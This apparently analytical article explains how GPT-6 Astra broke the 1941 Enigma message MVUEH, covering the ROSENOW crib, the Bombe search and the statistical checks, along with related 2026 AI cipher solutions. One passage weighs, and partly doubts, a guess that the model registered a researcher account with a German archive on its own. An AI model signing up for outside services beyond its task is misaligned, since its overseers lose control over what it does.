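A 14-letter crib can start at any of the first 69 letters of an 82-letter message. Some of these positions are impossible because an Enigma never turns a letter into itself.

ALQFI makes a convenient example of how this works, because Crypto Cellar Research prints both its ciphertext and its plaintext. Take XSTARAJARUSSAX as the crib, which also has 14 letters. Here are three neighbouring places in the outgoing copy:

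```
Letters 31 to 46       Z S P M M L F M Y Z M A G J D W
Crib from letter 31    X S T A R A J A R U S S A X
Crib from letter 32      X S T A R A J A R U S S A X
Crib from letter 33        X S T A R A J A R U S S A X
```

The crib cannot start at letter 31, because its S would stand under the S of the ciphertext. Starting at letter 32 causes no such clash, and the words do start there in the plaintext. Starting at letter 33 causes no clash either, but that position is wrong. The message has 86 letters, so there are 73 possible positions for the crib. The rule eliminates 29 of them and leaves 44. Two of the 44 are correct, since the town appears twice with an X on either side. The other 42 are false, but the rule cannot identify them.

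A 14-letter crib avoids a clash at about 58 per cent of places on average, so the rule should leave about 40 of the 69 places in MVUEH (69 × 0.58). A single ROSENOW would have had 76 places, of which about 58 would have remained. The rule takes almost no work to apply, but it gives no information about wheels, rings or cables, so Astra needed a Bombe to find those.

### The simulator, the Bombe and the four billion combinations

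Weierud reports that Astra wrote an Enigma simulator and a Bombe, in Python and C++, and then began a thorough search with the ROSENOW crib. He does not say which program was in which language. Programmers often use Python for code that changes between experiments and C++ for calculations that run billions of times, so the Bombe's inner loop was probably in C++. Astra must have had some form of simulator earlier, because even trying a known key requires one.

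The crib ROSENOWROSENOW suited a Bombe well because it has only six different letters and O occurs four times. A guess about the cable for O therefore affects four places in the crib, which gives the program more chances to find a contradiction. The signature XROEMEINSBERTA, which left Sullivan and Weierud with 3,600 candidates, is just as long but has eleven different letters. Neither Weierud's account nor the press reports give the number of candidates that ROSENOWROSENOW left.

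The crib also ended before the turnover of the left-hand wheel, which had been one of the obstacles to earlier searches. The translation puts the request for an immediate reply after the place names. In the German, that request includes the words *Sofort Funkantwort*, which take up 17 letters, so the second ROSENOW must have ended by letter 65. The left-hand wheel did not move until letter 72, so a program that assumed it never moved could still find the right setting from the crib's 14 letters.

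The middle wheel was less predictable. It moves about once every 26 letters, so there was an even chance that it would move during a 14-letter crib. A Bombe that ignores this possibility can reject the true setting, but allowing for it means testing many more settings. Weierud does not describe how Astra's program handled this.

O'Sullivan (2026), in *A Nazi dispatch that remained secret for 85 years was deciphered*, an article on the website IrishDentist.ie, writes that the model found the text after trying more than four billion combinations. The article gives no source for the number and does not define a combination. The combinations can hardly have been complete daily keys, because four billion is only about one 40-billionth of the 159 quintillion possible keys, and a search that small would have been extremely unlikely to include the right one.

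Four billion is a plausible number for a crib search if the combinations were settings of the wheels. Testing each of the 1,054,560 wheel orders and positions with the crib in 40 places takes about 42 million tests. Varying the ring setting of the right-hand wheel, to allow for a move of the middle wheel at any point, multiplies this by 26, to about 1.1 billion. Varying the middle ring as well multiplies it by 26 again, to about 28.5 billion. Four billion lies between the last two totals, but this does not confirm it, because nearly any large number would fit some way of counting.

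Life.ru and IT之家 both report that Astra worked for about ten hours at its "Extra High" setting, with specialised agents, but that includes reading archives and writing programs. Neither gives the time for the final search or the hardware that ran it. Ordinary hardware was probably enough, since Ostwald and Weierud's software Bombe found all ten cables of a longer message within seconds.

On 22 September, in the comments on Schneier's post, Weierud wrote that only Leffer had all the logs. Weierud's account of the steps is an expert's summary based on part of the evidence. According to IT之家, the site also offers the code and search data for download, including software that reproduces the main steps of the search. The animated Enigma on the site replays the decryption with the finished key but does not repeat the search.

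### From a match to a complete key

Leffer and Astra finally found a place in the message where the crib fitted and worked out the machine settings, which turned the other 68 letters into coherent German, IT之家 reports. The readable text is evidence that the settings were right, because a wrong setting that fits the crib by chance is very unlikely to produce German in the rest of the message as well.

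They were also needed to complete the key. A crib gives information about the plugboard only through the letters in it and in the ciphertext aligned with it. For ROSENOWROSENOW, that is on average about 14 of the 26 letters, though each cable found this way also identifies the letter at its other end. The remaining cables have to be worked out from the rest of the message, where a missing cable garbles some letters and leaves the others legible.

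Nor does a crib directly reveal the ring settings. It shows how the wiring of each wheel stood at a certain moment, but the same wiring position can result from 26 combinations of ring setting and window letter. To tell them apart, a codebreaker needs to know when the wheels moved, since the notches are on the rings, and needs the header as well. *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* gives the recovered settings, and the message itself contains the information that determines each ring:

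| Part of the key | Recovered setting | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, left to right | II, V, III | The crib and the rest of the text |
| Left-hand ring | H | The header |
| Middle ring | M | The left-hand wheel moves at letter 72 |
| Right-hand ring | F | The middle wheel moves at letters 19, 45 and 71 |

The turnover at letter 72 made the message harder to find by statistics, but once the text was legible, it showed where the notch of the middle wheel was and so fixed the middle ring at M. Without such a turnover, the body of the message would have left several possible settings for that ring.

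The 82 letters of the body can't reveal the left-hand ring setting, because there is no further wheel for that ring's notch to move. The setting had to come from the recorded header, which was one of the reasons for choosing MVUEH. Each of the 26 possible settings implies a different first letter for the starting position and a different wiring position when the windows show GTA. With the ring at H, the body must have started at RWD, and typing KCI at GTA does give RWD. A wrong setting could match all three letters only by chance.

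A receiver needs all three ring settings to be right to use the key in the normal way. Leffer's site lets visitors change the right-hand ring from F to G while the windows still start at RWD. The wiring of the right-hand wheel is then off by one position from the first letter onward, and the message no longer decrypts to German.

The plugboard pairs complete the key. The simulator on Leffer's site contains them, since it could not decrypt the message otherwise, but neither Weierud's account nor the press reports list them.

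## How the solution was checked and what the text says

The words ROSENOWROSENOW in the decrypted text did not by themselves prove that the settings were right, because Astra had searched for settings that would put them there. Some wrong keys would also produce them by chance. At any one place in the message, a wrong key has about one chance in 25 of turning each cipher letter into the matching letter of the crib (25 rather than 26, because an Enigma never leaves a letter unchanged). About one wrong key in 25¹⁴, or 37 quintillion, gets all 14 letters right. There are 159 quintillion daily keys, so roughly four wrong ones fit at each place. The crib had about 40 possible places, which makes some 170 false keys for the whole message.

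The other 68 letters separate the true key from these 170 false ones. Because the redundancy is 3.1 bits per letter, each extra letter makes a wrong key about nine times less likely to give readable German. Over 68 letters, the chance for one wrong key falls to about 1 in 10⁶³, and the chance that any of the 170 gives German is about 1 in 10⁶¹. The estimate is crude, but even if it were too low by a factor of a billion billion, the chance would be negligible.

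### The German text and its two slips

The recovered text is German, in the clipped style of a radio message. IT之家 quotes these parts of it:

| German | English | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| BTTE | please | for *Bitte* |
| Angabe des Marschweges | statement of the route of march | probably enciphered with Q for CH |
| ROSENOW ROSENOW | Rosenow, Rosenow | the crib |
| Sofort Funkantwort | immediate reply by radio | |
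| WASCHBBSCH | Waschbusch | the signature |

They take up about 64 of the 82 letters. The rest must include the words translated as "I am in" and the Xs between phrases.

The sender misspelled BITTE ("please") as BTTE. If a cipher letter had been lost in copying or transmission, the rest of the message would have decrypted to nonsense. The text continues in good German, so the operator never pressed the I.

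The second B in WASCHBBSCH may be there because the operator pressed B instead of U, or because someone later misheard or misread a cipher letter. Either error would leave the neighbouring letters intact. A surname is harder to restore than an ordinary word because the rest of the sentence gives no clue to its spelling. That is probably why *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* gives Waschbusch only as a tentative reading.

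Signatures in this traffic tend to come last, as HARTJENSTEIN does in ALQFI, so Waschbusch's probably did too. If so, its ten letters are among the last eleven, and a search that ignored the turnover of the left-hand wheel would have recovered the request but not the signature.

### Almost the same words as SIPVX

Weierud calls the texts of MVUEH and SIPVX almost identical and explains why MVUEH is twelve letters shorter. One letter is the missing I, and the other eleven come from the signature, which SIPVX has twice. WASCHBUSCH in full has ten letters, so the remaining one is presumably an X between the two signatures.

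Resemblance to SIPVX is a stricter test than readable German, because most readable German would not resemble that particular text. Fourteen of the matching letters don't count, since Astra took them from SIPVX. With a wrong key, each of the other 68 would have about a 1 in 26 chance of matching, so two or three would agree by chance. With the recovered key, nearly all of them agree after allowing for the missing I.

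The older solution is independent of the new one, because Shovkoplyas found it nine years earlier, with a different key and from a different set of cipher letters. It also supports the reading of the signature, since it contains the name twice.

### Whether the header was a separate test

With the recovered key, the header GTA KCI gives RWD, the rotor position at which the message starts. *German Army Enigma Keys for July 1941, Batch B*, which Crypto Cellar Research last updated in August 2017, already lists GTA KCI beside MVUEH, so nobody could have adjusted the header to fit. But the agreement is independent evidence only if Astra did not use the header to find the key.

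A Bombe needs only the crib to search for the settings. In *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, Leffer writes that the crib narrowed down the settings and that the other 68 letters and the header "tested the result". This implies that Astra did not use the header when it searched with the crib, though only the full logs could confirm this.

The header is weaker evidence because it was also used to choose the left-hand ring setting from 26 possibilities. A wrong solution would have a 1 in 17,576 chance of matching three given letters, but trying 26 settings raises that to 1 in 676. The header is therefore a useful extra check, but it is far weaker than the 68 letters, and the other evidence for the solution would be enough without it.

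Correct solutions sometimes fail this check. In the same list of keys, the headers of ANERF, a message of 13 July, and XNRLR, of 18 July, work only with one letter changed. The header of LYASO, of 1 July, gives no credible ring setting, even with the most likely corrections, although Crypto Cellar Research gives a key for the message. The header of MVUEH works as recorded.

### Could the corrections have forced a fit?

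The strongest reason to doubt the solution is that the reconstructed ciphertext does not fully match either copy. A solver can get almost any letter the German text needs by changing the cipher letter at that position. With enough changes, any key could produce almost any text, so a wrong key could look right.

Weierud does not give the number or positions of the "several errors" in the transcription of the received copy. But one can answer the doubt without the exact count by working out how many changes a forced fit would take.

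If the solver may change any k of the 68 letters outside the crib, there are 68! ÷ (k! × (68 − k)!) ways to choose the letters and 25ᵏ ways to replace them. The changes can multiply a false key's chances by at most the product of these two numbers.

| Letters changed | Ways to change them | Chance that any of the 170 false keys gives German |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10⁶¹ |
| 5 | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10⁴⁷ |
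| 10 | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10³⁶ |
| 20 | 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 25 | 10⁵³ | 1 in 10⁸ |

The last row is for the worst copies in the collection, in which up to 30 per cent of the letters are wrong. In MVUEH that would be about 25 letters, and "several" suggests far fewer. Even with 25 changes, the chance of a forced fit would be one in a hundred million. Errors under the crib weaken the argument a little. If one of those 14 letters may also be wrong, the number of false keys rises from 170 to nearly 60,000, which takes two or three zeros off each figure in the last column.

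The table's assumptions also favor the doubter, because they allow the solver to change letters on which both copies agree. If the solver only chooses between two recorded readings, each disputed letter multiplies the possibilities by two instead of 25. Twenty-five such choices would give about 34 million versions of the ciphertext, which is negligible compared with 10⁶¹.

The solver also did not add or drop any letters in MVUEH. Crypto Cellar Research listed the message with 82 letters of ciphertext seven weeks before the break, and the solution has 82. Adding or dropping letters is sometimes legitimate. In WRMKX, a message of 27 June 1941, Crypto Cellar Research removed six letters at the start, which were a garbled repeat of the identifying group, and marked a gap for a letter missing further on.

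The slips in the text also suggest that the solution is genuine. According to IT之家, Leffer sees them this way because someone who invented a text would probably have tidied it up. A careful forger could plant mistakes, but the signature still reads WASCHBBSCH, and a solver who was altering the ciphertext to get good German could have corrected it by changing a single cipher letter.

### Weierud's validation

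Leffer wrote to Weierud on 15 September 2026, the second day of the work, and asked him to validate the break. Weierud reports that he saw immediately that the key and the text were correct. Such a quick judgment is not surprising, because entering a key in a simulator takes a few minutes and the resulting text was nearly that of a message he already knew. Weierud was also an especially good judge because he had spent more than two decades on this collection and had played no part in the search.

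The validation covers the result but not every step that led to it, since Weierud has seen only some of the logs. When his account appeared, he was still going through them to find out how Astra had broken the message.

IT之家 wrote on 17 September that outside experts had yet to examine the published code, data and analysis. Weierud's page bears the same date, so outside examination of the key and the text had already taken place. IT之家 also warned that the software on Leffer's site can repeat the calculations but can't prove that the solution is the only possible one, or that the message is historically what it seems to be.

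The estimates above deal with the first of these reservations. The second is about whether the documents are genuine, and the second copy helps to answer it. The received form reached Weierud through Werther's papers, and the outgoing form was in the German federal archive. It would be hard to explain why both exist unless a station really sent this message.

Anyone can check the decryption without Leffer's software by using an accurate simulator set to reflector B (the standard Army reflector) and the recovered key, with RWD in the windows. Crypto Cellar Research advises people who try its messages to make sure their simulator moves the wheels correctly. This matters more than usual with MVUEH, because a program that leaves out the middle wheel's extra step will garble the text from letter 72 onward.

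### One request, two keys

The solution does not explain why nearly the same request reached the same station twice, under two different keys. The suspicion that both came from one separate network doesn't account for this, because the two keys also differ from each other. SIPVX shares its wheel order with the main key of the day. Two unrelated keys would match in this way only once in 60 times, so this may be a coincidence or a sign of an unexplained connection between them.

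None of the fourteen keys that Crypto Cellar Research lists for July has MVUEH's wheel order of II, V, III, so the sender did not use one of those keys by mistake. The list has no key for 11 July, but that day's main key can also be ruled out. The main key of 12 July had wheel II on the left and wheel V in the middle, as MVUEH does, and the German authorities did not leave a wheel in the same place on consecutive days. The sender may still have used a key from some other day or network. Another message that night, ABUNY, legitimately used the previous day's key. It arrived at 01:00 on 10 July under the key of 9 July because the sender had prepared it before midnight.

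SIPVX may also have been a second attempt, sent with another key because the quartermaster's station couldn't read MVUEH. It has the next number in the station's log, spells *Bitte* correctly, and gives the signature twice, all of which would fit this explanation. This is a guess, and no published record of a query or a reply supports it.

The location of Rosenow is uncertain. IT之家 places it in Germany, but that is doubtful because the messages come from units advancing into the Soviet Union. It is also unclear why a request for an immediate reply took more than five hours to reach the quartermaster's station.

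## How much the model did on its own

Leffer told GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break any of the unbroken Enigma messages on Crypto Cellar Research. According to Weierud, Leffer gave no other direction, and the model broke MVUEH "entirely on its own". Weierud calls this the most astonishing thing about the break.

Weierud seems to use the phrase to mean that Leffer contributed no codebreaking ideas. On this reading, Leffer didn't pick the message, suggest the crib or tell the model to write a Bombe. He may still have stepped in occasionally, for example to restart a stalled session or to choose between options the model offered. The crib came from Shovkoplyas's solution of SIPVX, so the phrase can't mean that the model used nobody else's work.

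Leffer's background makes Weierud's view easier to believe. IT之家 describes him as a product development coach at Bloomberg LP in New York, and O'Sullivan writes that he had no experience of cryptography. He is unlikely to have thought of the ROSENOW crib or worked out how to test it. But someone who knows nothing about Enigma can still tell a model to drop an unproductive search, and such an instruction can matter a good deal.

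The many press reports of an AI working alone add little evidence, because they probably all go back to Weierud's page. They appeared after it, between 22 and 26 September. Schneier quotes Weierud's passage at length. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma : le message qui résistait depuis 2005 cassé en deux jours* (2026), a French news report, repeats that the model chose its own target, and Tyson uses "autonomous AI" in his headline.

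### Who did which part

| Part of the work | GPT-6 Astra | Leffer | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | No part | Pointed the model to the unbroken messages | Had posted the messages as a challenge |
| Choosing the message | Chose MVUEH, according to Weierud | "We chose" it, according to his site | Had listed it as unbroken, probably on a separate key |
| Research | Compared the copies and the known keys, looked up archive files | No separate part on record | Had published both copies and the known keys |
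| Guessing the crib | Linked MVUEH to SIPVX and settled on ROSENOW ROSENOW | Shares the credit in IT之家's report | Had solved SIPVX |
| Programming | Wrote the simulator and the Bombe | No part on record | Had invented the Bombe and published the wheel wirings |
| Searching | Ran the search | Decided which method came next, according to IT之家 | Had found that the known keys failed |
| Checking | Compared results with solved messages | Asked Weierud to validate the break | Weierud confirmed the key and text |
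| Publishing | Unknown | Made the website | Weierud published his own account |

Nobody disputes that Leffer set the goal or that Astra wrote the programs, but accounts differ about who directed the work in between. IT之家, in a section whose heading means "AI did not complete the break alone", describes Astra and several specialised agents as Leffer's tools. In its account, some agents analysed historical material, some wrote search programs, and others compared results with messages that codebreakers had already solved. Leffer decided which method to try next.

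IT之家 gives no source for this division of roles. It published its report on 17 September, the same date as Weierud's page, and drew on Leffer's case study and remarks. The case study uses "we", which could easily suggest that Leffer directed a team of agents. Weierud is the better source because he had corresponded with Leffer and read some of the logs. But he did not watch the work either, and he depended on what Leffer sent him.

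A paragraph later, IT之家 quotes Leffer as saying that he put 99 times more effort into the website about the break than into the break itself, which fits Weierud's version better. The work on MVUEH began on 14 September, and the report appeared at 18:31 Chinese time on the 17th. Even without sleep, starting at midnight in New York on the 14th, Leffer could have spent at most about 79 hours on the site, and one 99th of that is 48 minutes. He was surely exaggerating, and he may not have been counting hours at all, but the remark would still be odd if he had spent ten hours deciding what the model should do next.

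### The "we" on Leffer's site

In *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, Leffer writes "we" throughout, saying that "we investigated" the copies and "we chose this message" for its several kinds of evidence. Read literally, this contradicts Weierud, who says that the model chose the message. But "we" could mean Leffer and Astra together, or it could be the "we" that even lone authors use in scientific papers. The model may also have drafted some of the text, since the site has a ChatGPT web address and Leffer may have built it with OpenAI's tools. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to rely on "we" as evidence of who did what.

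Leffer is much more cautious than Weierud about the significance of the break. He credits modern computation and the work of earlier historians and cryptanalysts with the recovery of "this one message". He adds that it was not the original breaking of Enigma, and he does not claim that it was a first or a breakthrough for the whole collection.

Weierud is amazed mainly by how the model worked, while Leffer is cautious about how widely the result applies. Leffer's caution is sound because the attack depended on a related message that had been solved. The attack can't be used in the same form on a message whose wording nobody can guess well.

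### What the full logs would settle

Weierud wrote on Schneier's blog that only Leffer has the full logs. These would normally contain every instruction the person typed, every command the model issued and every result. The most useful part would be Leffer's messages after the first one. Weierud's description would be fair if Leffer only typed "continue" a few times, but if he typed "try the place names from SIPVX", the central idea would be his.

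The logs would also show when the ROSENOW crib first came up, what prompted it, how long each attempt took, and whether anyone corrected Astra's reading of the faint pencil letters. They would show who gave up on the earlier approaches, which matters because dropping a failing approach at the right time is a large part of codebreaking.

In a log, the commands and their results are better evidence of what a model did than its notes about its progress, which are its own summary and can be wrong. The code and search data on Leffer's site can't replace the log, because readers can't tell from a finished program whose idea it was.

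Even complete logs would cover only one successful investigation. Neither Weierud nor IT之家 mentions a second run from the same instruction, so outsiders cannot tell how often Astra would choose MVUEH again, think of the same crib and find the key, or whether its success was partly luck.

### Ten hours, two days, and weeks or months

Press reports give the time as ten hours or two days, and the two figures are compatible. The two days are 14 and 15 September, the dates Leffer's site gives for the investigation. The ten hours are Leffer's figure, as reported by IT之家, for the time Astra spent on the problem, from the first archive research to the final cross-checks.

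Leffer didn't specify in his remark whether the ten hours were elapsed time or the total for all the agents. The difference matters because Astra used several agents and ran experiments in parallel. For example, three agents working side by side for ten hours would have done thirty hours of work, whereas a total of ten hours would mean that less time passed on the clock.

Weierud estimates that a human researcher would have needed weeks or months to do what the model did in two days. Two 40-hour weeks are eight times as long as ten hours, and two months of such weeks are about 35 times as long. These ratios depend on Weierud's estimate, which is an expert's impression. Nobody has timed a person on the same task.

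The only figure for human work that Weierud gives in support is the several weeks he spent on the files in the German federal archive. This is a weak comparison, because Astra did not repeat that work. That research turned up whole collections of radio messages, many of which matched messages already on Weierud's list. Only catalogue records appear in Astra's log, and the model had not managed to see the scans.

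How long the codebreaking itself would have taken without Astra depends on who was doing it. Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud already had software Bombes, so once one of them had thought of the crib, he could probably have run the search within days. A programmer who knew nothing about Enigma would first have had to learn how the wheels step, write and debug a simulator and a Bombe, and read through the records of the collection. He would probably have needed weeks or months. Leffer was closer to the second case, so Astra probably saved him a lot of time.

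MVUEH was solved nine years after SIPVX, and the text of SIPVX was available as a source of cribs for all that time. The delay doesn't show how difficult MVUEH was to solve, because Weierud and the others had hundreds of other messages to work on, and there is no record of how many hours anyone spent on this one.

### Two file numbers from the federal archive

Weierud could not explain one entry in the logs he had. In it, Astra cited two volumes of radio messages in the German federal archive, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b. Both numbers are correct, but neither was on Weierud's website.

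The site did contain a clue, a note about the collections found in the archive, which Weierud had added to his list of messages in July 2026. One of these collections came from the logistics command of the SS-Totenkopf Division. Weierud thinks that Astra found this note and followed it up. The note names the archive and the command but gives no file numbers, so the model must have got them from somewhere else.

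Michael Donnelly, a reader of Schneier's blog, wondered why nobody could tell where the numbers came from, since the logs should have recorded it. He added that looking at the archive's digitised collections would not have involved hacking. Weierud replied that he did not have the complete logs. He thought the model might have registered a researcher account with the archive, but was not sure that the archive allows chatbots. In his article, he had also considered that Astra might have found the files elsewhere.

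These are guesses, and a simpler one fits the log entry. According to the entry, Astra had inspected catalogue records, the archive's viewer had not yet shown it the relevant scans, and it had sent no correspondence. An archive's catalogue links descriptions of files to their numbers, so a search for the division or its logistics command, both named in Weierud's note, could have produced the two numbers without access to the documents. That Astra had not seen the scans also counts slightly against the researcher account, although an account might not have given it access to them either.

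Weierud was also puzzled by the entry's statement that Astra had traced the received messages to a "private collection". This probably refers to Werther's papers, which Sullivan and Weierud had described in their 2005 paper. Leffer's site links to that paper. If so, Astra could have based the statement on the 2005 paper and needed no secret source.

In his comment on Schneier's blog, Weierud doubted that the archive files mattered to the break, and the rest of the evidence supports him. Astra needed a good copy of the enciphered letters, but a facsimile of the outgoing copy was already on Crypto Cellar Research. The crib came from SIPVX, whose key was on the same website. According to the log entry, Astra searched for the original form of the received copy, which it never found. Weierud was interested in how far the model had gone in looking for primary sources. A person checking an old document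 would do the same, but Astra had been told only to break a message.

### What the model inherited

Weierud and Sullivan had done much of the preparatory work over more than twenty years. Since August 2017, anyone has been able to take the key of SIPVX from Crypto Cellar Research's list of keys for July 1941, enter it in a simulator and read the doubled place name.

The same page explains how to decipher message 101, DEROP, of 5 July 1941, which gives anyone writing an Enigma simulator a way to test it. With that day's key, the header AIK SUD gives WER as the starting position. A correct simulator will then turn the message into German and finish with its wheels at WLN. Dozens of other solved messages can be used in the same way. It is not known whether Astra ran such tests, but they allow a model to find mistakes in its own program without a human expert.

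Astra wrote new programs, but they used the method of the Bombe, which was already well known. The project's main page links to a paper by Sullivan on using a Bombe against naval Enigma messages.

The facsimile of the outgoing copy was the most recent contribution. Crypto Cellar Research announced the new copies in the summer of 2026, about six weeks before Leffer set the model to work. It isn't clear whether the message could have been broken without the facsimile. If one of the errors in the older transcription was in the 14 letters under the crib, anyone who tried ROSENOWROSENOW before July 2026 would have failed. If those letters were all correct, the same attack could have worked at any time after June 2017.

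In either case, Astra found the pieces in public sources and put them together. This is less than solving an Enigma message from scratch, but more than running a program somebody else had written.

### Errors in the press coverage

Some press reports exaggerate the model's achievement. In *GPT-6 Astra descifra en dos días un mensaje criptográfico*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, Alvy (2026) writes that an AI did in its spare time what hundreds of cryptanalysts had failed to do in decades. The published history of the collection names only a handful of people who solved messages from it, and no source gives the number who tried this one. The remark about spare time is presumably a joke. Astra worked on MVUEH because Leffer had given it the task.

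Both surviving copies of the message come from German stations, and there is no evidence that Bletchley Park ever worked on it. IT之家 nevertheless calls it an intercepted telegram. This suggests that Allied codebreakers picked up the message and could not read it, and that the model succeeded where Bletchley Park had failed. The article's statement that the message went unbroken for 83 years is also wrong, though less misleading, since 1941 to 2026 is 85 years.

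O'Sullivan describes the clue from the other message as the possibility that the two messages shared military words or formulas. The clue was actually the doubled place name, which is much more specific. A search for any common military phrase would have been far larger and far less likely to succeed.

Reports also disagree about how many messages remain. On 23 September Actu Alt Plus gave 12, which matches the 14 on Crypto Cellar Research's list of 27 July less MVUEH and FMNGI, a message that another AI-assisted attack had broken on 20 September. Four days later, Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) gave seven. Begeek may have also left out the four messages from September and October 1941 and WEUWY, which the list marks as a duplicate of a message counted elsewhere, but this is only a guess, and seven is too low for the July list as a whole. Leffer's instruction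 covered any of the unbroken messages, and Astra is known to have solved one. Neither Weierud nor Leffer reports whether it tried the others.

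## Other old ciphers solved with AI in 2026, and how modern encryption differs

Five days after the MVUEH break, on 20 September 2026, Jack Willis broke another message from the same collection with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. Begeek describes Willis as a cryptanalyst. The message, FMNGI, dates from 31 July 1941. Weierud announced the break on Schneier's blog two days later and wrote that the success with MVUEH had inspired it.

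### A frequent signature opens FMNGI

FMNGI is even shorter than MVUEH. Five of its 63 letters are the unenciphered identifier, which leaves 58 letters of ciphertext. A search without a crib needs about 80 letters to be reliable, so this attack also used a crib. It was XHARTJENSTEINX, the surname Hartjenstein between two of the Xs that operators used as full stops. Weierud calls the name a very frequent signature. It also ends the message ALQFI, which came from the logistics command of the SS-Totenkopf Division, and one of FMNGI's two message numbers comes from the same command's series.

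Like ROSENOWROSENOW, the crib has 14 letters, but it is less useful to a Bombe because it contains ten different letters instead of six and none occurs more than twice, so a wrong guess about a cable leads to fewer contradictions. But a signature usually comes last, so a codebreaker could try the last 14 letters of FMNGI first, whereas the doubled place name could have been almost anywhere in MVUEH.

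The other 44 letters are enough to check the solution. By the same rough calculation as for MVUEH, about a hundred false keys would produce the signature somewhere in the message, and the chance that any of them would also turn the rest into German is about 1 in 10³⁹.

Willis gave Claude much more direction than Leffer had given Astra, according to Begeek. Kurfürst (2026) also writes, in the Czech news report *GPT-6 Astra a Claude Opus 5 rozluštily dvě zprávy ze stroje Enigma*, that Claude got more hints from a human. Neither source lists the hints. The important hint would be the signature. If Willis suggested it, the central idea was his, and Claude mostly did the programming and searching. Weierud's wording fits this division of work. He writes that FMNGI was broken "with the help of" Claude and that Astra broke MVUEH on its own.

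Willis reported the solution to Weierud on 21 September, and Weierud accepted it. No published account gives the duration of the attack, but Leffer and Astra had finished with MVUEH by 15 September, so an attack inspired by their success can't have lasted more than about five days.

FMNGI therefore shows that another person could use the same kind of attack with a different model on a different message. It provides little evidence of how often a model would succeed without such help.

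### Seven messages left, or eleven

The lists on Crypto Cellar Research explain why some press reports counted twelve unbroken messages and others seven:

| Change to the list | Date in 2026 | Messages left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27 July | 14 |
| Solution of ALGXZ, of 2 October 1941 | by 1 August | 13 |
| Solution of MVUEH | 15 September | 12 |
| Solution of FMNGI | 20 September | 11 |
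| Leaving out three messages that may not be Enigma | | 8 |
| Leaving out WEUWY, which is the same as message 140 | | 7 |

The count of seven comes from Weierud himself. Begeek adds that one more message has a known text but an unknown key, and WEUWY fits that description. The count of twelve in Actu Alt Plus matches the list as it was before FMNGI was solved.

At the end of September 2026, seven messages from 1941 that are almost certainly Enigma remained unsolved. Five of them have 55 letters of ciphertext or fewer, and the longest, RXPSB, has gaps in its transcription, so Begeek's view that the end of the list now looks much closer may be too hopeful.

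The count also covers only this collection. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the YouTube channel Veritasium had just challenged its viewers to decrypt a 72-letter message from the German Navy, which used its own versions of Enigma.

### A radio message from November 1918

Astra also solved a German radio message from 27 November 1918, at the end of the First World War. The message used ADFGVX, a pencil-and-paper cipher unrelated to Enigma. A developer who publishes under the name Prinz reported the solution, and Williams (2026) described it on the technology site Hackaday in *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally*.

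The sender has a grid of six rows and six columns that contains the 26 letters and ten digits in a secret order. The letters A, D, F, G, V and X label both the rows and the columns, because their Morse signals are easy to tell apart. Each character of the message becomes two letters, one for its row and one for its column. The sender then writes all these letters in rows under a keyword, puts the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters, and sends the text column by column. In Williams' example, a five-letter word has become AGXGDDDXXF and the keyword is CANDY:

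```
Before sorting    C A N D Y      After sorting    A C D N Y
                  A G X G D                       G A G X D
                  D D X X F                       D D X X F
```

Reading down the sorted columns gives GDADGXXXDF. The first letter of the word was the pair AG, but the G is now first and the A third. This separation makes the cipher hard to solve because a codebreaker cannot simply count which pairs are common.

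The French codebreaker Georges Painvin nevertheless solved ADFGVX messages in 1918, reportedly working until it made him ill. The modern codebreaker George Lasry solved most of the messages printed in a book by J. Rives Childs, and ScienceBlogs (2017) reported that about 20 remained unsolved. Historians learned about the German withdrawal from Romania and the effects of the Kiel mutiny on communications from the decrypted messages.

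The keyword of the 27 November message is TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, "troop movement". Researchers already knew this key but thought the Germans had introduced it in December. If that date discouraged them from trying it on a November message, the message stayed unread because of a fairly small oversight. The known key was earlier work that a model could use, like the solution of SIPVX in the case of MVUEH, but Williams doesn't explain how Astra arrived at the key.

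The text is a report on the movements of a British ship near Sevastopol, and it matches the position of HMS Canterbury on the dates in the message. This is good evidence for the solution, because a wrong key would be very unlikely to produce a German sentence that also matched a real ship's position. Williams doesn't name any outside expert who has confirmed the result, or say what the developer did or how long the work took.

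### Ciphers from 1809 and the 1650s

Carter Church used AI to decipher a Napoleonic letter from 1809. The oldest of these ciphers is by Sir Thomas Urquhart, a seventeenth-century Scottish writer who ended his book *Logopandecteision* with two lines of 32 numbers each. The puzzle is known as the Cyphral Distich (a distich is a pair of lines of verse). In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026), the AI testing company Vals AI reports that it gave the puzzle to another Anthropic model as an open task, and that the model solved it within a day.

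Solvers had only sixty-four numbers to work with, and no related letter or list of keys like those that helped with MVUEH. Jaff nevertheless calls the solution "quite embarrassing for humans in hindsight", which suggests that it was simpler than people had expected. The puzzle may have gone unsolved for 370 years partly because it was difficult and partly because few people spent long on it.

### What codebreakers think of the change

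Weierud writes that "as an old cryptanalyst" he is "still in awe" of the MVUEH break. Williams was more impressed by Painvin and the others who read such messages in 1918 without a computer. One can hold both opinions, since Painvin had to work out how to attack a new cipher during a war, and Astra, though it had a century of published work to draw on, found a solution that the people who did that work had missed.

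A quotation in TechRadar's headline offers another explanation, that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". This fits FMNGI fairly well, because the signature was common, the Bombe is an old method, and a patient person could have tried the two together. It fits MVUEH less well, because the model also had to choose a promising message and notice its connection with SIPVX. Persistence matters in both cases, since enthusiasts have jobs and other interests, while a model can try the twentieth idea as carefully as the first.

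Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on cryptography, argues that verification is now the bottleneck, because models produce surprising results faster than researchers can check them. This is much less of a problem for the Enigma messages, since anyone can test a key in a simulator. An expert may need much longer to assess a proposed attack on a modern cipher, particularly if running the attack would take more computing power than anyone has.

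### Why a solved Enigma message does not threaten modern encryption

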